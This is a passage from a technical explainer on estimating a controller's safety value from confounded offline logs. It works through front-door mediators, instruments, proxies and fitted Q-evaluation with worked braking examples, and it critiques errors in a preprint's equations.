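That assumption is hard to give up. In the two-state example, the recorded failure rate of action 1 is zero, so its estimated harm rate relative to action 0 is also zero. Its true harm rate is 45 percent, because when $W=1$ action 1 fails nine times in ten and action 0 never fails. With the correct failure rates, 45 percent for action 1 and 5 percent for action 0, an analyst could at least conclude that the harm rate is between 40 and 45 percent.

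Li, Wu and Shi acknowledge that their method depends critically on the absence of unmeasured confounders and that the observed data cannot verify this assumption. They leave bounding the maximum harm rate under such confounding to future work. With a mediator, one could recover the correct failure rates, but not how the two potential outcomes are related within one person. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) instead limits the risk of a bad outcome under the new policy, even with confounding. Like the whole-episode criterion, this approach does not require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

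## When recorded data determine the safety value

A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the recorded data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. A quantity is not identifiable if two models satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of recorded data but give the quantity different values.

### Two models with the same records

Such a pair is easy to build from Jing and Nakahira's two-state example. The decision-maker never takes action 1 when $W=1$, so the log does not depend on what action 1 would do in that condition. Model A keeps the original probability of 0.1 that action 1 leads to a safe next state when $W=1$. Model B is identical except that this probability is 1.

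| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of action 1 when $W=1$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of records with action 0, next state safe | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Share of records with action 0, next state unsafe | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Share of records with action 1, next state safe | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of records with action 1, next state unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| True safety of action 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Chance of staying safe for five steps with action 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

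Models A and B produce the same records, but action 1 almost certainly causes harm within five steps in model A and never causes harm in model B.

Even without the gap, the log would not determine the safety value. In the variant where the decision-maker takes action 1 by mistake in 5 percent of the cases with $W=1$, every combination occurs, but the recorded safety of action 1 is about 0.92 while its true safety is still 0.55. These records fit equally well with a rival model without confounding, in which the decision-maker picks action 1 at random 27.5 percent of the time and the true safety of action 1 is 0.92. Any log of states and actions from the confounded model has such a rival, in which the decision-maker ignores $W$ and the true probabilities equal the recorded ones. Such a log can therefore neither prove nor rule out confounding.

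Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about actions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. For example, the first layer includes what a log shows about hard braking, the second includes whether braking hard now would avoid an accident, and the third includes whether hard braking prevented a past accident. The safety value belongs to the second layer and individual harm to the third.

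*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives assumptions under which the value of any policy that does not depend on the confounder can be identified from a log that includes a mediator. The assumptions concern the confounder's memory, the coverage of the data and the mediator itself. Jing and Nakahira apply the result to the safety value.

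### A confounder without memory

The confounded Markov decision process already assumes that, given the current state, the confounder is independent of everything that came before:

$$W_t \perp \{W_\tau, X_\tau, U_\tau\}_{\tau<t} \mid X_t$$

A driver's lasting fatigue breaks this assumption. For example, an assistance system might take over the brakes while a person continues to steer. In the records, tired drivers brake late and steer badly, so fatigue affects both the action, braking, and the next state. A driver who is tired now will still be tired at the next step.

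Suppose half the drivers are tired, and a braking policy keeps the car safe at each step with probability 1 for alert drivers and 0.8 for tired ones. The average probability at the first step is 0.9. If each driver's fatigue stays the same throughout, the chance of five safe steps is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^5$, or 66 percent. If fatigue were redrawn at each step, the chance would fall to $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, because the failures would no longer be concentrated among the same drivers.

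The error is more dangerous when earlier actions influence the confounder, a case that Shi and colleagues' assumption also excludes. For example, hard braking heats the brakes, which makes them less effective. If the log omits brake temperature and comes from drivers who seldom braked hard twice in a row, safety estimates based on it will be too high for a controller that often does.

The records can refute this assumption. If it holds, earlier records don't help predict the next state once the current state, action and mediator are known. If weak braking a minute ago still predicts trouble now, even once these are known, the assumption is false. The remedy is to add a variable to the state, such as brake temperature or hours since the driver last rested. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the effect of a lasting factor may be too small to detect in a limited log.

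### Coverage of actions and mediator values

The records must also contain the cases that the calculation uses. With a mediator, they must include every action that the new policy might take in each state it can reach. Each mediator value that those actions can produce must also occur together with every action that the earlier decision-makers took in that state. Shi and colleagues meet both requirements by assuming that the relevant probabilities of actions and mediator values stay above some positive minimum.

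The second requirement fails if the action fully determines the mediator, so the mediator must have some random variation of its own. Suppose the mediator is the pressure in a car's brakes and the pedal position fixes it exactly. High pressure then occurs only after hard braking, so the log contains no evidence of what high pressure would have done when the driver chose to brake gently.

Unlike the gap in the two-state example, an analyst can detect gaps of this kind by counting combinations of the two variables, because the log contains both. The mediator also means that action 1 need not occur when $W=1$. The decision-maker does take action 0 when $W=1$, so it is enough that the mediator values that action 1 produces sometimes follow action 0.

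### The three front-door conditions

The remaining assumptions come from Pearl's front-door criterion. They involve *back-door paths*, which are chains of causal links between two variables that start with an arrow pointing into the first. A common cause of the two variables creates such a path. Suppose, for example, that the action is the position of the brake pedal, the mediator $M_t$ is the brake pressure at the wheels, and the confounder is how slippery the road is.

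1. **The action affects the next state only through the mediator.** Brake lights break this condition. Pressing the pedal switches them on, the driver behind slows down, and a collision becomes less likely whatever the brake pressure. Without this condition, Shi and colleagues note, the records identify only the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, and not the value of a policy. (Jing and Nakahira's version of this condition names the wrong variables.)
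2. **Nothing hidden affects both the action and the mediator.** Formally, the state blocks every back-door path from $U_t$ to $M_t$. Anti-lock brakes break this condition, because they release pressure on ice, and the driver is reacting to the same ice.
3. **Nothing hidden affects both the mediator and the next state.** Formally, the state and action together block every back-door path from $M_t$ to $X_{t+1}$. An unrecorded heavy load breaks this condition in a van whose brakes adjust to weight, because the load raises the pressure and also lengthens the stopping distance.

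The confounder may still affect both the action and the next state, as long as it affects the mediator only through the action. Shi and colleagues prove that three recorded distributions then determine how the system behaves under any policy: how often each action occurs in each state, how the mediator responds to the action, and how the next state depends on the state, action and mediator. The front-door calculation in the next section combines these three distributions.

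In a simulation with 100-step episodes, repeated 200 times, an estimator that assumes no confounding stayed biased regardless of the number of episodes, while the error of the mediator-based estimator shrank towards zero. The simulation satisfies the conditions by design, because the rule that generates the mediator does not use the confounder.

In a real application, we cannot use the log to test any of the three conditions, because no pattern in it can contradict them. For any recorded frequencies of states, actions, mediator values and next states, we can construct a model in which a hidden instruction $W$ determines the action, the mediator responds to the action as it does in the records, and the next state depends on the mediator and $W$. This model satisfies all three conditions. Because $W$ always matches the action, the model can also reproduce every recorded frequency.

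Evidence for these conditions has to come from outside the recorded data. To test the second condition, engineers could have a machine press the pedal by a set amount on slippery and dry test tracks and compare the resulting brake pressure. This test measures only the mediator, brake pressure, so it does not require risking the outcome the guarantee is meant to prevent.

### Mediators proposed in practice

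Shi and colleagues suggest mediators in three fields. Their main application is to a ride-hailing company that decides whether to recommend a discount programme to a customer. During storms or large events, which the data do not record, the company's staff sometimes step in to discourage requests in crowded areas. The proposed mediator is the final discount on the ride, which can differ from the programme's discount because other promotions may apply.

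These other promotions give the mediator the variation it needs, but they are also its main weakness. If the company cuts promotions during the same storms, the weather affects the action, the discount and the demand for rides, which breaks the second and third conditions. The first condition fails if the recommendation changes behaviour by itself, for instance by reminding customers that the app exists. However, software sets the discount, so the company can check in the code exactly which inputs it uses. That makes the second condition easier to defend here than in the other two cases.

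In the policing example, the action is to label a district as dangerous, the mediator is the number of police sent there, and the outcome is the number of crimes discovered. Shi and colleagues argue that, given the label, available resources determine the allocation. But officers may stop more people in a district they believe is dangerous, even if the number of officers stays the same, and this effect bypasses the mediator. Commanders may also send officers because of the same local knowledge that led to the label. The number of crimes discovered is also a poor measure of safety, since sending fewer police can reduce it without reducing the number committed.

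In the medical example, the treatment is the action and the dosage is the mediator. The confounder is the patient's attitude, such as a preference for conservative treatment or a tendency to follow the doctor's advice strictly. Shi and colleagues argue that age, weight and clinical condition determine the dose once the treatment is fixed. This is plausible for the dose a doctor prescribes but less so for the dose a patient takes, because a reluctant patient may skip pills. If the log omits a clinical factor that affects both dose and recovery, such as kidney function, the third condition fails too.

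Dosage has a more basic problem as a mediator if the action is a choice between different drugs. Twenty milligrams of one drug is not equivalent to twenty milligrams of another, so the dose alone does not capture the action's whole effect. Adding the drug's name to the mediator would solve this but eliminate coverage, since "20 mg of drug A" never occurs among patients who received drug B. Dosage could work as a mediator if the action were a choice between, say, a cautious and an aggressive plan for the same drug, with overlapping doses.

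### Recorded confounders

The simplest alternative to a mediator is to record the confounder itself, or enough of it. Let $B_t$ be the recorded part. Wang and colleagues use Pearl's *back-door criterion*, which has two requirements. The action must not affect $B_t$, and $B_t$ together with the state must block every back-door path from the action to the next state. Then

$$P(x' \mid x, do(u)) = \sum_b P(b \mid x)\, P(x' \mid x,u,b)$$

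This has the same form as the online formula, with the recorded $b$ in place of the latent confounder.

In Wang and colleagues' medical example, a doctor prescribes a drug after noticing that a patient has lost their appetite. Appetite loss can cause weight loss, so the drug appears to cause weight loss even if it is harmless. If nurses' notes record appetite, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients with the same appetite. The new controller does not need the notes, because the formula averages over appetite. $B_t$ must exclude symptoms that appear after treatment, because the drug may have caused them.

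This method needs every action to occur under every relevant condition. Adding $W$ to the log of the original two-state example would not identify the safety of action 1, because the log has no cases of action 1 with $W=1$, but it would reveal that these cases are missing. In the variant with 5 percent mistakes, the formula gives the correct value, 0.55. An analyst can count the cases of each action under each recorded condition but cannot test whether $B_t$ includes every confounder that matters.

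### Instrumental variables

An *instrumental variable* $Z_t$ is independent of the confounder, changes the action, and affects what happens next only through the action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses instruments to identify a policy's value and demonstrates the method on simulated data modelled on kidney-transplant patients' records. The method still requires a memoryless confounder.

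*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* gives an identifying equation for the average next state. For the probability that the next state is safe, the corresponding equation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,U_t) \mid X_t=x, Z_t=z\big] = P(X_{t+1}\in\mathcal{C} \mid X_t=x, Z_t=z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Under the right assumptions, the solution $g(x,u)$ is the safety of action $u$ when the controller sets it. When there is more than one step, the value of the next state replaces the safe-or-unsafe outcome.

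Suppose a car displays a brake warning at random on half of the occasions when it is in a certain state. Drivers brake hard 60 percent of the time with the warning and 20 percent of the time without it. The next state is safe in 95 percent of cases with the warning and 93 percent without. The two equations are

$$0.6\,g(\text{hard}) + 0.4\,g(\text{gentle}) = 0.95, \qquad 0.2\,g(\text{hard}) + 0.8\,g(\text{gentle}) = 0.93$$

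and their solution is 0.97 for hard braking and 0.92 for gentle braking. If the warning also makes drivers look up and steer away from danger, it affects safety by a second route, and the solution is wrong.

The equation must also have only one solution, a requirement called *completeness*. Two values of the instrument are enough for two actions if the values lead to different rates of hard braking, but they are too few for five actions.

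*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that the confounder adds to or subtracts from the outcome but does not change the effect of the action. The driving simulation violates this assumption because slipperiness weakens the brakes, and the two-state example violates it too. Suppose the decision-maker in that example takes action 1 only when given a random prompt. With the prompt, they take action 1 in 25 percent of cases, and the next state is safe in 97.5 percent. Without it, they always take action 0, and the next state is safe in 95 percent. Solving the equations gives a safety of 0.95 for action 0, which is correct, and 1.05 for action 1, which is impossible. Action 1 does improve safety by 10 percentage points when $W=0$, the only condition in which the prompt changes the action, but the equations also apply this gain to $W=1$. In other cases, the same mistake can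 produce a believable number.

Methods that use instrumental variables differ in how much coverage they need from the recorded data. Fu and colleagues' value-function method needs data covering the states and actions the best policy would visit. Their alternative, which reweights the recorded rewards, needs coverage for every policy under consideration.

### Proxies for the hidden state

Even when nobody recorded the confounder, the log may contain imperfect measurements of it, called *proxies*. Two proxies can be enough to determine the safety value if their errors are unrelated. The second proxy $Z_2$ must be independent of both the action and the first proxy $Z_1$, given the confounder and the state. $Z_1$ must be independent of the next state, given the confounder, state and action.

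The method looks for a *bridge function* $h$, which converts readings of the second proxy into safety. It must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(Z_2,u,x) \mid Z_1,\, U_t=u,\, X_t=x\big] = P(X_{t+1}\in\mathcal{C} \mid Z_1,\, U_t=u,\, X_t=x)$$

for each value of $Z_1$, and the safety of the action is then

$$P(X_{t+1}\in\mathcal{C} \mid X_t=x, do(u)) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(Z_2,u,x) \mid X_t=x\big]$$

In the two-state example with 5 percent mistakes, suppose $W=1$ means ice. Two road sensors each give the correct reading 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The log contains the following data for the uses of action 1.

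| First sensor | Second sensor reads "ice" | Next state safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| "Ice" | 37.1% | 74.3% |

Safety falls by 23.5 percentage points as the share of "ice" readings from the second sensor rises by 15.7 points, a drop of 1.5 points for each additional point of "ice" readings. Across all visits to the state, with all actions included, the second sensor reads "ice" half the time. Extending the line from 21.5 to 50 percent "ice" readings gives a safety of 55 percent, the true value. The bridge function behind this line is 1.3 for a "dry" reading and −0.2 for an "ice" reading. These values are not probabilities, and they fall outside the range from 0 to 1 to compensate for the second sensor's errors.

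The first sensor is needed to separate the uses of action 1 into groups with different amounts of ice. In the original example, action 1 never occurs on ice, so both groups would contain only dry roads, leaving no line to extend. The proxies must also distinguish all the conditions that matter. If the road could be dry, wet or icy and the sensors had only two values, several bridge functions would generally fit the records.

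Proxies can also handle a confounder that carries over from step to step. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) studies partially observable models, where the hidden state is such a confounder. Its method uses past and current observations as the two proxies, and the bridge functions satisfy a series of equations that run backwards in time, much like the Bellman equation. For a tired driver, the proxies might be earlier and current lane-keeping. The method works only if the observations reveal enough about the hidden state.

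### Combining data sources

Even a perfect correction for confounding shows how safe an action is only in the environment where the data were recorded. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers data from two environments, both different from the one where the controller will operate. In its example, a health authority facing an influenza outbreak might have data on the same strain from other regions and on related strains from its own region.

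The sequential version of the method relies on a recorded side variable $O_t$ that affects the next state but, given the current state, is independent of both the action and the confounder. The first source must share the target's response to actions for each value of $O_t$. The second must share how common each value is. The target's transition probabilities are then

$$P^{*}(x' \mid x, do(u)) = \sum_o P^{(1)}(x' \mid x,o,do(u))\; P^{(2)}(o \mid x)$$

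Let $O_t$ be a gust of wind that hits a car just after the driver has acted. Suppose braking keeps the car safe 99 percent of the time without a gust and 90 percent with one. In the city where this model of car has been driving, gusts occur at 10 percent of steps, so braking is safe 98.1 percent of the time. Records of another model of car in the target city show gusts at 40 percent of steps. The formula gives 95.4 percent for the target city, so the risk is about two and a half times as high as in the first city.

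The first factor in the formula still contains $do(u)$, so the first source also needs to be corrected for confounding. The paper does this with an instrument, which must now provide enough information about both the action and the side variable for the equation to have only one solution. A random brake warning is unrelated to gusts, so it would not meet this requirement unless the analyst solved the equation separately for steps with and without a gust.

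For single decisions, the paper also combines two data sources through a mediator. It uses one source to estimate how the outcome responds to the mediator, and the other to estimate how the mediator responds to the action. Unlike the front-door conditions, the method allows hidden factors to affect the mediator, but it needs instruments in the first source and proxies in the second. The printed proxy conditions appear to contain an error. They require the second proxy to be independent of the action and the first proxy given the state alone, rather than given the state and the confounder. Under these conditions, the left-hand side of the bridge equation cannot vary with the first proxy, so a solution exists only if the confounder does not bias the result in the second source.

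For other causal structures, the paper relies on an existing algorithm that takes a diagram of the causes and a list of how the environments differ. The algorithm returns a formula whenever the available information determines the answer, and otherwise reports failure. The analyst must supply both the diagram and the list, and an error in either can make the result wrong.

On their own, the equations in the sequential result identify only the average next state and the average reward, a limitation that matters particularly for safety. To obtain the full transition probabilities, the paper assumes that the next state follows a normal distribution with a known spread. If a car's average next speed is 2 km/h below the limit, the chance of exceeding it is about 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 km/h and 16 percent with a standard deviation of 2 km/h.

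## Calculating the safety value through a mediator

If a mediator satisfies the three front-door conditions, an analyst can calculate the effect of an action without measuring the confounder. The calculation splits this effect into two links, one from the action to the mediator and one from the mediator to the next state. Only the second link needs correcting for confounding. Pearl's front-door adjustment does this for a single decision, and Shi and colleagues apply it at every step of an episode. Jing and Nakahira use Shi and colleagues' method to calculate the safety value, but the preprint of their paper contains an error in the last stage that reintroduces the confounding.

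### The formula for one step

A mediator adds one stage to each step of the confounded model. After the behaviour policy picks action $u$, the mediator takes the value $m$ with probability $P(m \mid x,u)$, and the next state is $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x,m,w)$. Under the front-door conditions, $w$ does not directly affect the mediator, and $u$ affects the next state only through the mediator.

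When the controller sets the action to $u$, the probability of the next state is therefore

$$P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_m P(m \mid x,u) \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, P(x' \mid x,m,w)$$

We can compute $P(m \mid x,u)$ directly from the log, but the inner sum contains the unrecorded variable $w$, which we remove in three steps. Let $u'$ be the action that the earlier decision-maker took.

1. Split the distribution of the confounder by recorded action: $P(w \mid x) = \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid x)\,P(w \mid x,u')$.
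2. Add the mediator to the condition. The mediator responds only to the state and the action, so once these are known, its value contains no further information about the confounder: $P(w \mid x,u') = P(w \mid x,u',m)$.
3. Sum over $w$. The action affects the next state only through the mediator, so $\sum_w P(w \mid x,u',m)\,P(x' \mid x,m,w) = P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u',m)$. This is a frequency that the log supplies.

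Putting these together gives the front-door formula:

$$P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_m P(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid x)\, P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u',m)$$

The formula contains two actions. The action the controller sets, $u$, appears only in the probability of the mediator. The recorded action, $u'$, ranges over the actions the earlier decision-maker took in state $x$.

Wang and colleagues describe the calculation as two successive back-door adjustments. The link from action to mediator needs no adjustment beyond the state. For the link from mediator to next state, adjusting for the recorded action substitutes for adjusting for the unrecorded confounder. The only back-door path runs from the mediator back through the action to the confounder, then forward to the next state, and conditioning on the recorded action blocks it. The inner sum over $u'$ is therefore $P(x' \mid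 x, do(m))$, the probability of $x'$ when an intervention sets the mediator to $m$.

### The two-state example with a mediator

Suppose the action in the two-state example is an order to a machine that can carry out manoeuvre 0 or manoeuvre 1. Whatever the value of $W$, the machine follows the order 90 percent of the time and otherwise carries out the other manoeuvre. The mediator $M$ is the manoeuvre it carries out, so $P(M=1 \mid U=1)=0.9$ and $P(M=1 \mid U=0)=0.1$.

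Safety depends on $M$ and $W$ as it previously depended on $U$ and $W$, so manoeuvre 1 is harmless when $W=0$ but fails nine times in ten when $W=1$. The decision-maker chooses orders as before and never gives order 1 when $W=1$. On average, 10,000 visits to the safe state produce these records:

| Order | Manoeuvre carried out | Cases | Next state safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1 |
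| 1 | 0 | 250 | 225 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 750 | 300 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 6,750 | 6,525 | 0.967 |

An analyst who ignores the manoeuvres finds that order 1 was safe in 2,475 of 2,500 cases (0.99) and order 0 in 6,825 of 7,500 (0.91).

The front-door formula starts with the manoeuvres. A quarter of the recorded orders were order 1 and three quarters were order 0, so the safety of each manoeuvre is

$$\text{manoeuvre 1:}\quad 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

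$$\text{manoeuvre 0:}\quad 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.967 = 0.95$$

These match the true values for actions 1 and 0 in the original example, where the action affected the next state directly. The formula then allows for the machine's mistakes:

$$\text{order 1:}\quad 0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.59$$

$$\text{order 0:}\quad 0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.91$$

Someone who knew $W$ could confirm both results. Order 1 is safe 99 percent of the time when $W=0$ and 19 percent when $W=1$, which averages to 59 percent. Order 0 is safe 91 percent of the time for either value of $W$, so confounding cannot distort its recorded safety.

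The formula recovers the safety of order 1 even though the decision-maker never gave that order when $W=1$. The evidence comes from the machine's mistakes, which amount to a small randomised experiment on the manoeuvres. $W$ was 1 in 5,000 of the 10,000 visits, and the decision-maker gave order 0 in all 5,000. The machine carried out manoeuvre 1 anyway in 500 of these visits, and 450 of them ended in the unsafe state. The log does not identify the 500 visits, but they are among the 750 cases of order 0 with manoeuvre 1, and they are why only 40 percent of those cases were safe.

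### Why the formula averages over the recorded action

When the machine carried out manoeuvre 1, the next state was safe in every case that followed order 1 but in only 40 percent of those that followed order 0. Because the order affects safety only through the manoeuvre, this difference comes from the confounder $W$. After order 1, $W$ is always 0, while after order 0 it is 1 in two thirds of cases. The recorded action therefore gives information about the conditions at the time.

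The new controller cannot observe $W$, so its orders provide no such clue. It will face $W=1$ half the time, whichever order it gives. Weighting the recorded orders by 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same share, since $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.5$.

The weights must be the frequencies in the records, $P(u' \mid x)$, even when the analyst is evaluating a different policy. Suppose the new policy gives each order half the time, and the analyst mistakenly uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5. This treats $W=1$ as occurring one third of the time and results in a safety of 0.72 for order 1.

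A worse mistake is to leave out the averaging and use only the records in which the decision-maker took the action in question. The law of total probability then gives

$$\sum_m P(m \mid x,u)\, P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u,m) = P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u)$$

For order 1, the result is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, the same as the confounded figure, so recording the mediator has not helped.

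Shi and colleagues also describe a way to reach the correct answer by reweighting the records. To evaluate action $u$, the analyst multiplies each recorded outcome by

$$\frac{P(m \mid x,u)}{P(m \mid x,u')}$$

which is the probability of the observed mediator value under the new action, divided by its probability under the recorded one. For order 1, the weight is 1 for every case in which the decision-maker gave that order. Cases of order 0 have a weight of 9 if the machine carried out manoeuvre 1 and 1/9 if it carried out manoeuvre 0. The weighted share of safe outcomes is

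$$\frac{2{,}250 + 225 + 9 \times 300 + 6{,}525/9}{10{,}000} = 0.59$$

The 750 cases of order 0 with manoeuvre 1 make up only 7.5 percent of the log, but they account for 2,700 of the 5,900 weighted safe outcomes. A more reliable machine would make the calculation more fragile. If it made a mistake once in a hundred orders, the log would contain only 75 such cases, each with a weight of 99. If it never made mistakes, the log would contain no such cases, and the coverage requirement would fail.

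### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The same records also fit a model without a confounder. Suppose order 1 switches on a warning light and other people keep clear when they see it, so the order affects safety separately from the manoeuvre. The true safety of order 1 could then be 0.99, as recorded, and the formula's answer of 0.59 would be wrong.

In that case the formula is too cautious, but a violation can also make it too optimistic. Suppose the machine's operators take extra care when $W=1$, so that order 0 leads to manoeuvre 1 in 5 percent of those visits instead of 10. Nothing else changes, including what would happen after order 1, so the true safety of order 1 is still 0.59. Because the log now contains fewer of the dangerous cases, the share of safe outcomes among cases of order 0 with manoeuvre 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and the formula gives order 1 a safety of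 0.69. The extra care changes the manoeuvre in only 250 of 10,000 visits but shifts the answer by ten percentage points.

### From one step to a whole episode

To evaluate a policy over an episode, Shi and colleagues apply the front-door formula at every step. For the safety value, their result becomes

$$V^\pi(x_0,H) = \sum \mathbf{1}\{x_0,\dots,x_H \in \mathcal{C}\} \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \Big[\sum_u \pi(u \mid x_t,H-t)\,P(m_t \mid x_t,u)\Big]\, P(u'_t \mid x_t)\, P_{\text{offline}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t,u'_t,m_t)$$

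The outer sum runs over all sequences of later states, recorded actions and mediator values. The indicator in front of the product keeps only the sequences in which every state is safe. The policy specifies $\pi$, and the analyst can estimate everything else from the log. Shi and colleagues give the formula for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The average over $\pi$ in the square brackets extends it to policies that choose actions at random.

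Multiplying the steps together in this way requires that the confounder have no memory. If the confounder depends on recent recorded events, Shi and colleagues suggest adding the last few states, actions, mediator values and rewards to the state, so that the same formula applies.

The direct sum quickly becomes too long to compute. With two states, two actions and two mediator values, a ten-step episode has $8^{10}$ sequences, or about a billion. A Bellman equation avoids this by working backwards one step at a time. It uses a Q-function that includes the mediator:

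$$Q_M^\pi(x,k,u',m) = \sum_{x'} P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u',m)\, V^\pi(x',k-1)$$

This definition applies when $x$ is safe and at least one step remains. $Q_M$ is the probability of finishing safely after a recorded step with action $u'$ and mediator value $m$, if policy $\pi$ is followed from the next state onward. The current step therefore follows the offline probabilities, and all later steps follow the online ones.

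Inserting the front-door formula into the ordinary Bellman equation for the safety value gives

$$Q^\pi(x,k,u) = \sum_m P(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid x)\, Q_M^\pi(x,k,u',m)$$

Averaging over the reference policy then gives the value of the state:

$$V^\pi(x,k) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x,k) \sum_m P(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid x)\, Q_M^\pi(x,k,u',m)$$

These equations define $V$ and $Q_M$ in terms of each other. The known values of $V$ with no steps left determine $Q_M$ with one step left, which determines $V$ with one step left, and so on back to the start of the episode.

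Wang and colleagues reach the same decomposition by treating the mediator as an extra state halfway through each step, which doubles the length of an episode from $H$ to $2H$. The value at the halfway point is the probability of finishing safely if something sets the mediator to $m$:

$$V^\pi_{1/2}(x,k,m) = \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid x)\, Q_M^\pi(x,k,u',m)$$

With one step left in the example, the halfway values are 0.55 for manoeuvre 1 and 0.95 for manoeuvre 0. The safety of an order is the average of these two values, weighted by how often that order leads to each manoeuvre.

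Suppose the reference policy picks the two orders with equal probability. The recursion gives the following chances of finishing safely from the safe state.

| Steps left | Order 1 now, then reference policy | Order 0 now, then reference policy | Reference policy throughout | Same, from confounded probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
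| 3 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The reference policy completes five steps safely about one time in four, but the estimate based on the confounded probabilities is about three times in four.

### Fitting the values to the records

An analyst can count the cases in each combination and work backwards when there are only a few states. With many positions, speeds and brake pressures, most combinations occur rarely or never, so the analyst needs a method that generalises from similar cases. Shi and colleagues use fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's Q-function by repeated regression, and Jing and Nakahira apply it to the relabelled records.

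1. Estimate $P(m \mid x,u)$ and $P(u' \mid x)$ from the log. These are ordinary prediction problems, so standard supervised learning methods can handle them.
2. Set $V(x,0)$ to 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. Choose any starting guess for $Q_M$ with one or more steps left.
3. Use the current $Q_M$ to calculate $V$ at every recorded next state, averaging over recorded actions, mediator values and the reference policy.
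4. Fit a new $Q_M$ that predicts these values from the current state, countdown, recorded action and mediator.
5. Repeat the calculation of $V$ and the fitting of $Q_M$ until $Q_M$ stops changing.

In each round, the regression chooses the function $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Big(\hat V(\hat X^i_{t+1},K^i_{t+1}) - Q(\hat X^i_t,K^i_t,U^i_t,M^i_t)\Big)^2$$

where $i$ numbers the recorded episodes and $\hat V$ comes from the previous round. Minimising squared error estimates the average of $\hat V$ among recorded steps with the same state, countdown, action and mediator value. This is an average under the offline probabilities, exactly as the definition of $Q_M$ requires. The regression itself therefore needs no correction for confounding. The correction takes place when the analyst averages over recorded actions to calculate $V$.

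Setting $V(x,0)$ by hand is essential. Jing and Nakahira's regression (their equation 44) includes the reward but sums only over steps 0 to $H-1$, and the only nonzero reward, for ending the episode in a safe state, comes at step $H$. A program that started with $Q_M=0$ and followed the equation literally would return a safety value of zero for every state and action.

Because of the countdown, the procedure ends after $H$ rounds. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible function, the first round gives correct values for one step left, the second for two steps left, and round $H$ for the full episode. Shi and colleagues work with episodes that have no fixed end, so their estimates settle gradually. They represent $Q_M$ as a weighted sum of randomly generated wave-shaped functions and stop when the weights change by less than 0.0001 between rounds.

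The method also works for a continuous mediator such as brake pressure. An integral then replaces the sum over $m$, and the analyst has to estimate the mediator's probability density. Shi and colleagues suggest smoothing over nearby observations if there are few variables and using a neural network that outputs a mixture of distributions if there are many.

They test their full estimator, which combines the fitted values with reweighting, in a simulation with 20-step episodes. As the number of episodes rose 16-fold, from 20 to 320, its mean squared error fell by the same factor. The error of a standard estimator that assumes no confounding fell by a factor of less than 3. Rival methods that treated the mediator as part of the state, without front-door averaging, also remained badly biased.

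The correction reversed the result in Shi and colleagues' analysis of a week of real ride-hailing requests in one city. They compared two policies for offering a 20 percent discount. The random policy offers it to a random half of customers, and the targeted policy offers it to 70 percent of customers in areas with many more idle drivers than requests and 30 percent elsewhere. The mediator-based estimate of the targeted policy's advantage was 0.63 on a scaled measure of revenue, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.23. The standard estimate was −0.96, which favours the random policy, but its interval, from −2.07 to 0.14, included zero.

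Nobody knows the true difference for the real data. Shi and colleagues find their result more credible partly because they expected targeted discounts to work better. In a simulator they built from the same records, the targeted policy was better by 0.17, which lies inside the mediator-based interval and just outside the standard one. This is weak support for their result, because any confounding in the records may also have affected the simulator.

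### An inconsistency in Jing and Nakahira's equations

In their June 2025 preprint, Jing and Nakahira calculate $V$ correctly but make a mistake when they convert $Q_M$ into the Q-values that the controller uses.

| Equation in the preprint | What it does | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Defines $Q_M$ with online probabilities | A valid definition |
| 43 | Replaces the online probability of the next state, given action and mediator, with the offline one | Only if confounding does not affect the next state |
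| 44 and 51 | Fit and express $Q_M$ with offline probabilities | For the offline $Q_M$, once $V(x,0)$ is set |
| 48 | States the front-door formula | Under the front-door conditions |
| 52 | Calculates $V$ by averaging over recorded actions | For either $Q_M$ |
| 53 | Calculates $Q$ by averaging $Q_M$ over the mediator, with the action held at $u$ | Only for the online $Q_M$ |
| 54 | Replaces the online mediator probabilities in equation 53 with offline ones | Only for the online $Q_M$ |

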